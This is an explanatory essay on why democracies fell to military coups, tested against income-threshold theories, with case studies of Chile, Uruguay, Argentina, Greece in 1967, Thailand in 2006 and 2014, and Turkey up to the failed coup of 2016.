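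By then, industrial growth had also produced many more officers, civil servants and managers with technical training. O'Donnell argued that they came to see elections as the obstacle and joined forces to shut unions and voters out. He called the result bureaucratic authoritarianism because the armed forces governed as an institution, alongside civilian experts, whereas older Latin American dictatorships had often served one strongman. If he was right, democracy in South America should have become less secure as industry advanced, at least for a while.

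Przeworski and Limongi looked for such a stretch in their worldwide data and found only a partial match. They used the rates at which regimes fell in each income band to calculate the share of countries that would be democracies in the long run. That share is 42 percent between $2,001 and $3,000, 33 percent between $3,001 and $4,000, and 72 percent between $4,001 and $5,000. The dip occurs because dictatorships were unusually durable in the middle band, not because democracies were at greater risk. Przeworski and Limongi concluded that O'Donnell had built his account on Argentina, the great exception, though they granted that he had carefully limited his claims to the southern part of South America.

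That reply rules out a general law, but O'Donnell had not proposed one. *Level of Development and Democracy* (Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán 2002) followed 19 Latin American countries from 1945 to 1996. It found that 59 percent of country-years were democratic at incomes of $1,200 to $1,799 (in 1980 dollars), 38 percent in the next band, 23 percent in the one above that, and 74 percent at $3,200 or more. Countries elsewhere with similar incomes showed no such dip. The paper also tested O'Donnell's explanation, the exhaustion of easy industrial growth, and found that neither it nor social inequality accounted for the pattern. These percentages measure how common democracy was, not how often it fell, and those for the upper bands come from few countries.

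The details of the three breakdowns fit O'Donnell's theory poorly. When he wrote, Chile and Uruguay were among the moderately developed countries whose democracies he contrasted with the authoritarian regimes of more and less developed ones. Uruguay, with fewer than three million people, had little prospect of building heavy industry under any government. And the juntas in Chile and, after 1976, Argentina cut tariffs and exposed local manufacturers to imports, whereas the theory predicted that they would help those manufacturers move into steel and machinery.

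O'Donnell later gave more weight to how threatened property owners and officers felt by organized workers, and this version explains the coups better than his earlier one. It works very well for Chile, where the government was taking over firms and farms. But nobody has a good way to measure that fear without using the coup itself as evidence.

Argentina can fairly be called an outlier, though the label doesn't explain why its democracy fell. Elected governments ruled there for about thirteen years between 1963 and 1990. Even if its income was between $5,001 and $7,000 in all of those years, it had two breakdowns in thirteen years, while all other democracies in that range had none in roughly 220 combined years. Singling out the worst country after the fact exaggerates the contrast, but a difference that large still suggests that something about Argentina, most likely its army's habit of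 overruling voters, mattered more than its income.

### What the three had in common

| | Chile, 1973 | Uruguay, 1973 | Argentina, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1985 dollars) | 3,957 | 4,034 | 6,055 |
| Democratic since (Mainwaring's dates) | 1932 | 1942 | 1973 |
| Military coups in the previous 25 years | None | None | 1955, 1962, 1966 |
| Inflation | About 300 percent | Nearly 100 percent in 1972 | Above 300 percent in 1975 |
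| Guerrillas | Small groups | Beaten in 1972 | Weakened by early 1976 |
| Civilians behind the intervention | Main opposition parties, truck owners, business | The president himself | Business groups; party leaders stood aside |

Chile and Uruguay fell even though both democracies were well past the two decades after which Svolik finds a sharp drop in the risk of a coup. A history of coups wasn't necessary either, although Argentina's record surely made the next one easier to imagine. All three countries were in economic crisis, but that alone explains little. Przeworski and Limongi count 120 years in which income fell in democracies with incomes between $2,001 and $6,000, and only six of those years ended in a breakdown.

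Less obviously, elected leaders in all three countries had drawn the armed forces into domestic politics before democracy fell. Allende put officers in his cabinet in late 1972 to calm a truckers' strike. The governments of Uruguay and Argentina put the armed forces in charge of fighting guerrillas. This was part of a wider turn to internal security among Latin American armies, which the political scientist Alfred Stepan called the "new professionalism." In all three countries, officers then used their new role to demand more power.

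Regional politics also contributed. The Cuban revolution of 1959 had polarized Latin American politics, and by 1977, by Mainwaring's count, 16 of 19 countries had authoritarian governments. Plotters in Santiago and Buenos Aires could see that generals already ruled neighboring countries.

Rich democracies went through some of the same troubles in those decades. Italy had bombings by the far right and kidnappings by the far left, and in 1978 the Red Brigades murdered Aldo Moro, a former prime minister. The state left the fight mainly to police and magistrates, and no major party was asking the army to step in. The Communist Party, the largest in Western Europe, supported the government against the terrorists.

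Inflation is harder to compare, since few rich countries have seen it at Chilean levels. Israel did in 1984, when prices rose by more than 400 percent and its income was well above the threshold. After an inconclusive election that year, the two largest parties, which were bitter rivals, formed a joint government and brought inflation down in 1985.

Venezuela was the surviving democracy most like the three that fell. It was one of the richest countries in Latin America, fought its own guerrillas, and had two military revolts in 1962. In 1958, after a dictator fell, its main parties had agreed to respect election results and share cabinet posts. Oil money made that agreement easier to keep, so it is hard to say how much the pact and the oil money each contributed to democracy's survival.

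## How did a coup succeed in Greece, a NATO member, in 1967?

Democracies with incomes above $3,000 broke down in six countries before 1990, and of these, only Greece belonged to NATO. A few colonels took over Greece in one night while the generals were still considering a coup of their own, whereas in Chile and Argentina the armed forces moved together under their commanders.

### The quarrel over the army

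After the German occupation ended in 1944, Greek communists and royalists fought a civil war that lasted until 1949. Britain backed the royalists until 1947, when the United States took over that role. The government outlawed the Communist Party, and Greece joined NATO in 1952. The war left an officer corps that treated anti-communism as its main duty. Some officers, including the future dictator George Papadopoulos, joined a secret society called IDEA. In 1952, three years after the communists had lost, the society declared that only a dictatorship could solve Greece's problems.

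Conservative governments friendly to Washington ran Greece for over a decade. George Papandreou, leader of the Center Union, accused them of rigging the 1961 election, and in February 1964 he won with 53 percent of the vote. *Were the Eagle and the Phoenix Birds of a Feather* (Klarevas 2004) traces what followed.

Papandreou published documents about an alleged army plan to influence the 1961 vote. The young king, Constantine II, asked him to dismiss the officers who had investigated it, and Papandreou refused. Someone then leaked claims that his son Andreas led a conspiracy of left-wing officers called ASPIDA. The junta later tried to prove these claims and could not, according to an American diplomat who worked on Greece at the time. When Papandreou tried to replace senior officers and his defense minister, the minister would not leave without the King's order. The King objected that if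 Papandreou took over the defense ministry, he would control an investigation of his own son. The worry was reasonable, but the King's objection meant that an elected prime minister could not decide who ran the army. Papandreou resigned on July 15, 1965.

A series of weak governments followed, and Greece was due to vote on May 28, 1967. A CIA poll predicted that Papandreou would win by more than in 1964. Since he was about 80, the palace and the American embassy worried mostly about his son Andreas, who attacked the monarchy, NATO and American influence. On March 29 King Constantine told the American ambassador, Phillips Talbot, that he could not risk letting Andreas come to power. Klarevas concludes that the King was planning a coup with loyal generals. Constantine later denied that he had asked the Americans how they would react to one.

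### The night of April 21

Three officers led the conspiracy that moved first, and the CIA's *The Greek Junta* (1967), a memorandum written a month after the coup, briefly profiles them. Brigadier General Stylianos Pattakos commanded the tanks and infantry at the Armor Center just outside Athens, and had held his rank for only three months. Papadopoulos, 48, had graduated first in his class of cadets in 1940 and was a skilled organizer. Colonel Nikolaos Makarezos, also 48, had studied economics and served as military attaché in Bonn. Papadopoulos and Makarezos had both worked in the KYP, the Greek intelligence service, which was supposed to warn the government about plots, and Makarezos reportedly ran its information section on the night of the coup.

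The colonels used an existing plan. John Maury, the CIA's station chief in Athens, identified it as Prometheus, a NATO contingency plan for military control in a war or revolution. But according to the CIA's *Greece, Europe, and the US* (1970), senior officers feared a government that included communists and ordered a contingency plan for a coup, which the colonels who drafted it then carried out themselves. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages, since Andreas Papandreou said that somebody had revised Prometheus shortly before the coup to deal with a purely internal crisis. He had heard that American officers revised it, but nobody has produced proof.

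In the early hours of April 21, tanks took up positions around Athens while small mobile units went from house to house with lists of people to arrest. Paratroopers seized the Defense Ministry, and Pattakos's men took the parliament and the communications centers. The coup was over by 3:30 a.m., according to *45 years since the Colonels' Junta* in the Greek newspaper *Proto Thema*.

The soldiers arrested the conservative prime minister, Panagiotis Kanellopoulos, as well as the opposition. They took George Papandreou from his villa. Andreas hid on his roof and came down when a soldier held a gun to his 14-year-old son's head. Estimates of how many people the regime detained in the first weeks range from several thousand to more than 10,000. Penn State University Press, which published a memoir by the American diplomat Robert Keeley, puts the number at about 8,000.

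### Why the chain of command did not resist

The colonels had no formal authority over most of the army, but Papadopoulos had the loyalty of 50 or 60 company and battalion commanders, who "pulled guns on their superiors," in the words of the CIA analysts. Generals depended on officers at this level to pass their orders to the troops. The conspirators also needed very few units, because the army kept large combat forces in and around the capital.

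They also won over the chief of the army staff, Lieutenant General Grigorios Spandidakis. According to the historian Close, in *Military dictatorship 1967–1974*, he joined them during the night and ordered the NATO plan into effect. The CIA's 1967 memorandum reports that he joined only after the coup had succeeded. If Close is right, units elsewhere in Greece received a genuine order from their own chief, and officers who knew nothing of the conspiracy could obey it in good faith.

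Talbot (1967), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State*, reported early that afternoon that a small army group had started the coup without the high command. The service chiefs had been asked to cooperate, he wrote, and all seemed to have joined. He saw no sign of resistance. Many of the generals had little reason to fight for an election they wanted to stop, and they objected more to the colonels' insubordination than to their aims.

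Only King Constantine could still have rallied the army. When the American defense attaché telephoned the palace before dawn, Constantine asked him to get word to Washington and "have them send your army in." A minister in the overthrown government urged the King to mobilize the state against the coup, but he declined and swore in the new cabinet. He insisted only on a civilian prime minister, the prosecutor Konstantinos Kollias. Papadopoulos became "minister to the prime minister" and used the prime minister's powers himself.

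The King's consent helped the colonels a great deal because officers had sworn loyalty to him, but his refusals did little to hinder them. According to a State Department telegram sent four days after the coup, he had told the cabinet he would not sign the decree imposing martial law, though the government had already issued it in his name. The ministers did not react, and the decree stayed in force.

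### What Washington knew

Many Greeks believe that the United States installed the junta. Klarevas rejects this after reviewing documents that the US government published in 2002. The CIA had filed 15 reports on Papadopoulos's group since June 1965, but none in the two months before the coup. In January 1967 Maury told the head of the King's office that Americans would react very badly to unconstitutional measures. The embassy wanted to spend $200,000 to $300,000 on moderate candidates to keep the Papandreous out of power, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk turned the plan down as too risky. Klarevas finds it inconceivable that a government unwilling to fund candidates would have sponsored a coup.

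That is a good argument about Rusk and President Lyndon Johnson, but a weaker one about lower-ranking Americans. Keeley, who served at the embassy, thought that some intelligence staff who sympathized with the colonels might have known of the plot and kept quiet. Washington's warnings had also been softer than Maury's. When the King raised the idea of a coup that spring, the State Department told Talbot to oppose it in principle but to add that the American reaction "would depend on circumstances at the time." The King could have taken that as encouragement if he wanted to go ahead. As far as anyone has shown, the colonels never asked how the United States would react.

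### The King's counter-coup

The day after the coup, Rusk (1967), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Greece*, advised Constantine to stay in the country and bargain with the officers, because they needed him more than he seemed to think. Constantine tried this for some months, then attempted to overthrow them on December 13, 1967.

The King handled his move against the junta badly. Time's *Greece* reports that he asked Olympic Airways a few days ahead to keep two planes ready for him, which alerted the secret police. He announced the move in a letter, sent by messenger, telling the junta's military chief, General Odysseus Angelis, to take orders only from him. Then he flew north with his family to join loyal generals. Around midday Papadopoulos asked Talbot whether he had known about the King's plan, and Talbot told him flatly that the United States was not involved.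 Officers loyal to the junta arrested the King's generals in the north, and he fled to Rome.

The King had legal authority and the support of several senior commanders, but the colonels again had the support of the officers who directly controlled the troops. After eight months in power, the colonels had also had time to put their own men in important posts. When the King's counter-coup failed, they purged the armed forces, and no faction of the army challenged them as seriously until 1973.

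### How the allies reacted

Within days of the April coup, the United States stopped deliveries of planes, tanks and other heavy weapons but continued other military aid. At a meeting of NATO defense ministers, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told his Greek counterpart, Spandidakis, that it would be very hard to continue aid without a timetable for returning to constitutional rule. The colonels responded with a new constitution, which voters approved in 1968 under heavy official pressure, but they left its articles on free elections suspended.

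The King's flight gave the allies another chance to apply pressure, because they had recognized him as head of state and the regime had no clear legal standing without him. Time reported that no government offered to recognize the regime, and that the ambassadors of the United States, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany ignored Papadopoulos's invitation to a briefing. But the colonels appointed a regent and kept Constantine as king in name, and within weeks the allies resumed normal relations. Britain had continued to seek business in Greece after the coup. According to the investigative news site Declassified UK, a delegation from its Atomic Energy Authority spent five days there that December, presenting to ministers. The next month Amnesty International counted more than 2,700 people still in detention without trial.

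The Council of Europe, an organization of European democracies separate from NATO, took the strongest action against the junta. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a complaint against Greece in September 1967 under the European Convention on Human Rights. The junta replied that the Convention lets governments suspend some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In the proceedings, known as the *Greek case*, the European Commission of Human Rights decided by ten votes to five that Greece had not faced such an emergency on April 21. It also found that the regime had tortured prisoners. Greece left the Council in December 1969 to avoid suspension.

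NATO kept Greece as a member after the coup. The CIA expected this, because most member governments accepted the military argument for holding the alliance's southeastern flank as the Soviet navy grew in the Mediterranean. Portugal had also been a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949. By 1970 the colonels were spending about 75 percent more on the military and security services than Greece had spent in 1966. That September the Nixon administration resumed deliveries of heavy weapons to Greece.

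The pressure from abroad hurt the regime's reputation and won some concessions on paper, but it did not bring the regime down.

### The fall over Cyprus

In 1973 Papadopoulos abolished the monarchy, made himself president and promised elections. In November students occupied the Athens Polytechnic, and the army sent in a tank and killed civilians in the streets nearby. Eight days later Dimitrios Ioannidis, a hardliner who ran the military police, overthrew Papadopoulos.

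Ioannidis wanted Greece to unite with Cyprus, an independent island with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority. On July 15, 1974, the Cypriot National Guard, led by Greek officers, overthrew the island's president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later. The junta's general mobilization was chaotic, and Greece was in no state to fight. On July 23 the senior commanders gave up and called in civilian politicians. Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister, took the oath of office at 4 a.m. the next day. In 1970, CIA analysts had named a military disaster over Cyprus as one way the regime might fall.

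Greek courts tried the leaders of the coup in 1975 and sentenced Papadopoulos, Pattakos and Makarezos to death. The government commuted the sentences to life in prison.

### Was Greece wealthy or consolidated?

Greece was not wealthy. Its income per person of $3,176 was a little over half the threshold in the 1997 finding. The senior diplomat running the American embassy in 1965 called it a "small, poor country" in a strategic place. Democracies with incomes like Greece's fell fairly often, and Greece had been even poorer for most of the 1950s.

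Whether Greek democracy was consolidated by 1967 depends on the measure. Greece had held regular elections since 1946, so its democracy was about 21 years old, or not quite 18 counting from the end of the civil war. That is around the age at which Svolik finds that the risk of a coup drops. But elected governments had never fully controlled the army. Officers had overthrown governments repeatedly in the 1920s and 1930s, and the prime minister could not choose the army's leaders without the King's agreement. The law also banned the Communist Party.

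Greece is therefore not an exception to the rule that wealthy democracies rarely fall to coups. Its coup is stronger evidence against the idea that NATO membership was enough to protect those democracies. Greece had American bases and weapons, and the American ambassador opposed a coup, but the colonels seized power anyway.

Greece's return to democracy also shows the risk of inferring causes from income figures. Przeworski and Limongi calculate that democracy becomes more likely than dictatorship at an income of about $4,115 per person. They say Greece was "perhaps" one of the few countries that grew richer under a dictatorship and threw it off at about that level. The economy grew quickly under the colonels, but they fell when they did because they had blundered into a crisis with Turkey.

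Since 1974 the Greek army has stayed out of politics, apart from a plot by junta loyalists that the government broke up in February 1975. It stayed out even when the economy shrank by about a quarter after 2008 and the party system collapsed. By then Greece was well above the threshold, but it had also abolished the monarchy, purged the officer corps and joined the European Union. Its history alone cannot show which of these changes kept the army out.

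## Why did coups continue in Thailand and Turkey as incomes rose?

Greek officers stayed out of politics after 1974 as their country grew richer. Incomes in Thailand and Turkey also rose several times over after 1950, but soldiers there kept overthrowing or threatening elected governments. The Thai army seized power in 2006 and again in 2014, when Thailand was about as rich as Argentina had been in 1975. Turkey was well above that income when part of its armed forces attempted a coup in July 2016.

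### The Thai army and the king

Officers and civil servants ended Thailand's absolute monarchy in 1932. By the usual count, the country has had twelve successful coups since then, the latest in 2014. Paul Chambers, in *Thailand's Military*, counts fourteen. Totals differ partly because some cases are hard to classify. In 1948, for instance, the generals simply ordered a prime minister to resign a few months after installing him.

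Thai coup leaders run little risk if they succeed. They scrap the constitution, grant themselves amnesty and hold an election under new rules. Chambers lists this impunity among the reasons the army is the country's second most powerful institution, behind the monarchy. The king's attitude has often decided whether a coup succeeds. In April 1981 a group of colonels seized Bangkok with a large force, but the royal family left the city with the prime minister, General Prem Tinsulanonda, and the coup collapsed within three days.

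The army took power again in 1991. When the coup's leader made himself prime minister the next year, crowds filled the streets of Bangkok, soldiers shot dozens of people dead, and the general resigned after the king summoned him. For the next fourteen years Thailand had elected governments. *Thailand*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the country as promising at the end of the 1990s, when it had a large, educated middle class, a reformist constitution and a "free" rating from Freedom House.

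### The conflict over Thaksin and the coup of 2006

Thaksin Shinawatra, a former police officer who had made a fortune in telecommunications, won the 2001 election by promising cheap health care, village loans and relief from farm debt. The 1997 financial crisis had cut incomes more sharply in the provinces than in Bangkok, and according to CFR nearly 90 percent of Thailand's poor lived in rural areas. In 2005 his party won 377 of 500 seats, the first time a Thai party had won a majority on its own.

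Thaksin had a poor democratic record himself. Around 2,500 people died in the first three months of his "war on drugs" in 2003, many of them apparently killed by the police. He pressured newspapers and broadcasters that criticized him. He also promoted a cousin and former classmates to senior army posts, which angered the officers who were passed over.

In January 2006 Thaksin's family sold its telecom company to a Singaporean state fund for about $1.9 billion and paid no tax on the gain. Protesters wearing yellow, the king's color, demanded that he resign. He called a snap election for April, which the main opposition parties boycotted. King Bhumibol then told senior judges to resolve the crisis, and in May the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. In July Prem, by now head of the king's Privy Council, told army cadets that a government is like a jockey, who rides the horse but does not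 own it, and that soldiers belonged to the nation and the king.

On September 19, 2006, while Thaksin was at the United Nations in New York, the army commander, General Sonthi Boonyaratglin, sent tanks into Bangkok. Nobody fought back. The king received the plotters that night and endorsed them, and they chose one of the king's privy councillors as prime minister. According to The American Interest's *Why Building Democracy Is So Difficult* (2006), the middle class had forced the army back to barracks in 1992 but now silently supported it.

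The junta replaced the 1997 constitution with one that filled nearly half the Senate by appointment. A tribunal the junta had set up dissolved Thaksin's party and banned 111 of its leaders from politics for five years, but voters still elected his allies in December 2007.

Over the following year the yellow shirts occupied the prime minister's offices and Bangkok's airports, and the Constitutional Court removed two prime ministers, the first for being paid to host a television cooking show. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2008), written just after the first removal, described a city whose residents protested in the streets whenever politics turned against them, while the army either intervened or stayed close by. In December 2008 a faction of Thaksin's allies changed sides, reportedly with the army commander's encouragement, and the opposition Democrats took office without an election.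 Thaksin's supporters, in red shirts, occupied central Bangkok in 2010. More than 90 people died in the clashes and the army's crackdown.

### The coup of 2014

Thaksin's sister Yingluck won a majority in the 2011 election. Her government fell into crisis in November 2013, when its members of parliament passed an amnesty bill that would have let Thaksin return from exile without serving a prison sentence for corruption. The Senate rejected the bill, but the protests grew. Suthep Thaugsuban, a former deputy prime minister from the Democrat Party, led them through the People's Democratic Reform Committee. He wanted an unelected council to reform the country before any further election.

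Yingluck dissolved parliament in December. The Democrats boycotted the February election, and Suthep's followers stopped people from voting in parts of Bangkok and the south. In March the Constitutional Court annulled the election because voting had not taken place everywhere on the same day, even though the protesters had caused the disruption. In May the court removed Yingluck from office for transferring a security official in 2011.

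The army commander, General Prayut Chan-o-cha, declared martial law on May 20 and insisted that this was not a coup. Two days later he called the rival sides to talks at an army club in Bangkok. He asked Chaikasem Nitisiri, the caretaker justice minister, whether the government would resign. When Chaikasem said no, Prayut announced that he was taking power, and soldiers detained the people in the room.

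The following month Suthep told supporters that he had discussed ways to uproot Thaksin's influence with Prayut since 2010. The junta denied it. Whether or not the two men had these talks, nearly the same steps led to both coups: street protests, a snap election, a boycott, an annulment by the court, and then a coup against a caretaker government. Both times the generals dissolved the Senate but did not have to close the House of Representatives, because the prime minister had already dissolved it and the court had annulled the election to replace it.

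Prayut ruled for nine years, first as head of the junta and then as a civilian prime minister. For five years, his 2017 constitution let 250 senators picked by the junta join the lower house in choosing the prime minister. He kept his job that way after the 2019 election, although Thaksin's party had won the most seats.

### Did either coup break the threshold?

The original study classified a breakdown by the previous year's income, so the relevant years are 2005 and 2013. World Bank estimates put Thailand's income per person in those years at about $6,900 and $8,900 in 2005 dollars, or about $11,200 and $14,500 in 2011 dollars, which rest on a newer survey of prices. For comparison, Good Authority's *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016), by Jason Brownlee, puts Argentina's 1975 income at $8,043 in 2005 dollars. The table converts the Thai figures into 1985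 dollars in three ways.

| Method | Thailand, 2005 | Thailand, 2013 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to Argentina's 1975 income, in 2005 dollars | about $5,200 | about $6,700 | $6,055 |
| 2011 dollars, deflated by US consumer prices | about $5,400 | about $6,900 | $6,055 |
| 2011 dollars, deflated by the US GDP deflator | about $6,200 | about $8,100 | $6,055 |

In 2006 Thailand was just below the line set by Argentina's income on two methods and just above it on the third, so that year's coup is not a clear exception. In 2014 it was above the line on all three, by 10 to 33 percent. The low end of that range is within the margin of error for such figures, which helps explain why Brownlee and Miao, who leave out oil and gas income, judged that Thailand only came close. Thailand had most likely passed the line by a modest margin in 2014.

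Whether the 2006 and 2014 coups in Thailand ended a democracy depends on the measure. Thailand met Przeworski and Limongi's rule before both coups, because governments lost elections in 2001 and 2011 and left office. Polity scored the country at 9 before the first coup and 7 before the second, both democratic scores. The 2005 and 2011 elections were competitive and open to all adults, which are the Lexical Index's criteria. V-Dem's experts placed Thailand near their boundary between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy in the years before 2014. Freedom House lowered it from "free" to "partly free" before the 2006 coup and never moved it back. The Wilson Center fellow could still count 2014 as a breakdown because he used Freedom House's list of electoral democracies, a looser label than "free".

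The 2014 coup therefore probably ended a democracy above the threshold, which makes Thailand a likely counterexample to the claim that no democracy with an income above Argentina's has fallen to a coup. Thailand's coups don't contradict the narrower claim about old democracies, because elected government had lasted fourteen years when the army seized power in 2006 and only six when it did so again in 2014.

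### The border fighting of 2025 and the talk of another coup

Voters rejected the generals' parties in 2023. Move Forward, a young party that wanted to cut the army's privileges and soften the law against insulting the monarchy, came first. The appointed senators blocked its candidate for prime minister, and Thaksin's party, Pheu Thai, then formed a government with its old enemies. Chambers (2024) notes that in October 2024 a civilian government oversaw a full annual round of military promotions for the first time in eleven years.

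That government soon lost control of the army. According to Chambers's *Thailand 2025* (2026), Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra, Thaksin's daughter, called for calm after a border skirmish killed a Cambodian soldier in May 2025. General Boonsin Padklang, the army's regional commander, announced he would recognize only a map more favorable to Thailand than the one the two countries' boundary commission used. The army restricted border crossings. On June 15 Paetongtarn telephoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader, called him "Uncle" and told him that the general just wanted to "look cool". The Cambodian side recorded the call, and the recording leaked.

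Nationalists called Paetongtarn a traitor, and some speakers at a large rally in Bangkok on June 28 hinted that they would not object to a coup, but none came. The Constitutional Court suspended her on July 1. After landmines injured Thai soldiers that month, Boonsin said there was "no need to wait for orders from the government", and the army's commander, General Pana Klaeoplodtuk, backed him. Full-scale fighting broke out on July 24. Ministers negotiated a ceasefire four days later, but the fighting stopped only after senior officers from both sides met on July 29.

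Chambers takes that delay to mean that the army had to approve any ceasefire, but officers have to arrange the details of a ceasefire in any country, so the delay is weak evidence. A regional commander's public statement that he needed no orders is much better evidence. The palace seems to have sided with the soldiers, since a royal delegation brought gifts to troops on the border and met Boonsin in June.

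On August 29 the court permanently removed Paetongtarn from office. Pheu Thai nominated Chaikasem, who had refused to resign at the army club in 2014, to replace her, but parliament chose Anutin Charnvirakul by 311 votes to 152. Anutin leads Bhumjaithai, a party close to the army and the palace. The progressive People's Party, successor to Move Forward, backed him in return for an early election and constitutional reform.

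Talk of a coup revived before that election. In early February 2026 an audio clip spread online in which a man, apparently a politician, predicted a coup if the People's Party formed a government. Nation Thailand's *Army flatly denies coup threat in viral audio linked to People’s Party win* (2026) reported the army's reply that the speakers had no connection to it. Nation Thailand also reported that, a few days later, the army promised to stay neutral and told politicians to stop bringing it into their campaigns. Bhumjaithai then won decisively, so the election did not show how the army would have responded to a People's Party victory.

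*Thailand's Royalist Right Turn*, by the political scientist Thitinan Pongsudhirak, describes the result as the old guard's return to power after 26 years of turmoil. The fighting had helped the old guard by making the army popular again. Supalak Ganjanakhundee's *Thailand's Post-Authoritarian Praetorianism* (2025) argues that the fighting gave the army an answer to Thais who had asked why the country needed soldiers, and helped it oppose the People's Party's plans for military reform. According to Fulcrum's *Thailand's Defence Budget*, the new government has gone along with the army's wishes on spending and weapons.

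Tension on the border has continued, and Nation Thailand reported warning shots there in May 2026. In November 2026 Thai PBS's *2026 martial law alert in Thailand over Cambodia threat debunked as fake* (2026) corrected a viral claim that the government had declared martial law. The same month *Monarchy, police and military* (2026), a post on Political Prisoners in Thailand, a blog that opposes the royal insult law, summarized a new paper by Chambers on that year's promotions. He finds that the armed forces are still highly autonomous from elected officials, and that Pana's former classmates are taking both military and civilian security posts.

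Thailand's army is still involved in politics, although the country has gone twelve years without a coup. Judges have removed two prime ministers since 2024, and the party now in office suits the generals. A dataset that records only coups would miss this and make the country appear to be growing more stable.

### The Turkish army as guardian

Turkey had no king to endorse a coup, so its officers claimed to be protecting the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, himself a general, had founded in 1923. Atatürk's party lost the 1950 election and handed over power peacefully. The new prime minister, Adnan Menderes, harassed the press and in 1960 gave a committee of deputies from his own party sweeping powers to investigate the opposition. On May 27 of that year, a group of mostly middle-ranking officers overthrew him. They hanged him and two of his ministers in 1961, and later prime ministers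 knew that they too could be executed after a coup.

In 1961, Turkish officers put their political role into law. Article 35 of a statute on military service gave the armed forces the duty to protect the republic as the constitution defined it, which officers read as permission to intervene. The new constitution also created a National Security Council, where commanders sat with ministers and gave advice that was hard to refuse. Military courts tried soldiers, and the general staff largely ran its own promotions and budget.

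In March 1971 Turkey's military commanders sent the president a memorandum threatening to take over unless a strong government carried out reforms. Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned within hours, but parliament stayed open. Treisman follows Svolik in counting as a coup any removal of an elected government in which the armed forces use or threaten violence, so a memorandum like this one can qualify.

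By 1980 fighting between left-wing and right-wing militants in Turkey had killed about 5,000 people, inflation had reached about 100 percent, and parliament had failed for months to elect a president. General Kenan Evren took power on September 12 with the support of the whole chain of command. His regime detained some 650,000 people, closed every political party and wrote the 1982 constitution, which required governments to give priority to the National Security Council's decisions.

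Good Authority puts Turkey's income at about $3,200, $4,500 and $5,300 in the years of its three coups, in 2005 dollars. These are 40, 56 and 66 percent of the Argentine figure, so all three coups fit the original finding. By these estimates, Turkey in 1980 was about as rich as Chile and Uruguay were in 1973. But Turkey is missing from Przeworski and Limongi's list of the richest democracies that fell, so its income in the older tables they used must have been below $3,000 in 1985 dollars, less than half the threshold. New price surveys can change a country's estimated income relative to other countries by that much.

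The next intervention, which Turks call the "postmodern coup", needed even less force. On February 28, 1997, a few weeks after tanks had rolled through a town near Ankara, the generals on the security council gave Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist leading a coalition, a list of measures against religious schools and orders. Business groups, unions and much of the press also opposed him, and he resigned in June. The Constitutional Court banned his party the following January.

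### How the army lost its veto

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party, the AKP, grew out of the banned Islamist movement and won the 2002 election. In April 2007 it nominated Abdullah Gül, whose wife wore a headscarf, for the presidency. The general staff then posted a statement on its website declaring itself a defender of secularism. Prime ministers had given way to military pressure in 1971 and 1997, but Erdoğan's government said publicly that the general staff answered to the prime minister and called an early election. The AKP won 47 percent of the vote, and parliament elected Gül president.

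The government could do this because it was popular and the army's legal position was already weaker. Turkey had been a candidate for the European Union since 1999, and the EU expected civilian control of the army. Amendments in 2001 gave civilians the majority on the security council, and a 2003 law removed the council's executive powers and opened its top staff post to civilians. Many liberals and business owners who distrusted the AKP's religious roots supported these changes.

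Starting in 2007, Turkish prosecutors accused hundreds of officers and civilians of belonging to secret networks that planned to overthrow the government. In the largest military case, known as Sledgehammer, a court convicted more than 300 serving and retired officers in 2012. The prosecution relied on digital files supposedly written in 2003, but experts for the defense found that some used features of Microsoft Office 2007. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that the trial had violated the officers' rights, and a court acquitted all of them in a retrial the next year.

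In July 2011 the chief of the general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force left their posts together in protest at the arrests. In 2013 parliament rewrote Article 35 to cover only threats from abroad. By then the old guardians had been defeated, partly by democratic reform and partly by fabricated evidence. Many Turks believe that followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim preacher who had lived in Pennsylvania since 1999, forged the evidence while working in the police and courts, and that officers loyal to him took many of the vacant commands.

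Gülen's movement ran schools, newspapers and businesses, and had been Erdoğan's ally against the generals. The alliance broke down in 2013, when prosecutors widely seen as Gülenists opened a corruption case against people close to Erdoğan. He began removing suspected members from the police and the judiciary. In the summer of 2016, officers expected a similar purge of the armed forces at the August meeting on promotions.

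### The night of July 15, 2016

The plotters planned to move at 3 a.m. on Saturday, July 16, while most people slept. They would seize the chief of the general staff, capture Erdoğan at his holiday hotel in Marmaris, and declare martial law. On Friday afternoon, an army major told the intelligence service, MİT, that he had orders to help abduct its director. At around 6 p.m. the director met the chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, who closed the airspace to military flights and ordered tanks to stay in their barracks. The plotters realized that someone had informed on them and brought the operation forward to about 8:30 that evening.

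At around 9 p.m. officers in Akar's headquarters asked him to lead the coup. He refused, and they took him by helicopter to Akıncı air base outside Ankara. At around 10 p.m. soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, and jets flew low over Ankara. It was a warm Friday evening, and people were out or watching television. Shortly after 11 Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım, whom the plotters had not caught, said on air that part of the military was attempting an uprising.

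Soldiers held the state broadcaster and, just after midnight, made a newsreader announce that a "Peace at Home Council" had taken over. The soldiers had left private channels and the mobile network running. About fifteen minutes later, Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call on a phone that the presenter held up to the camera, and asked people to go into the streets. The call was repeated from mosque loudspeakers. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, told viewers that the attempt came from a small group and that the command opposed it.

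The plotters then used far more violence than those in any earlier Turkish coup. Helicopters and tanks fired on crowds, and aircraft bombed parliament and the police special forces. At the army's special forces headquarters, a sergeant shot the general who had come to take command, and other soldiers killed the sergeant. Erdoğan had left Marmaris by the time commandos reached his hotel there, and he landed in Istanbul at around 3:20 a.m. The soldiers on the bridge surrendered soon after dawn. About 250 people, not counting plotters, were killed, and more than 2,000 were wounded.

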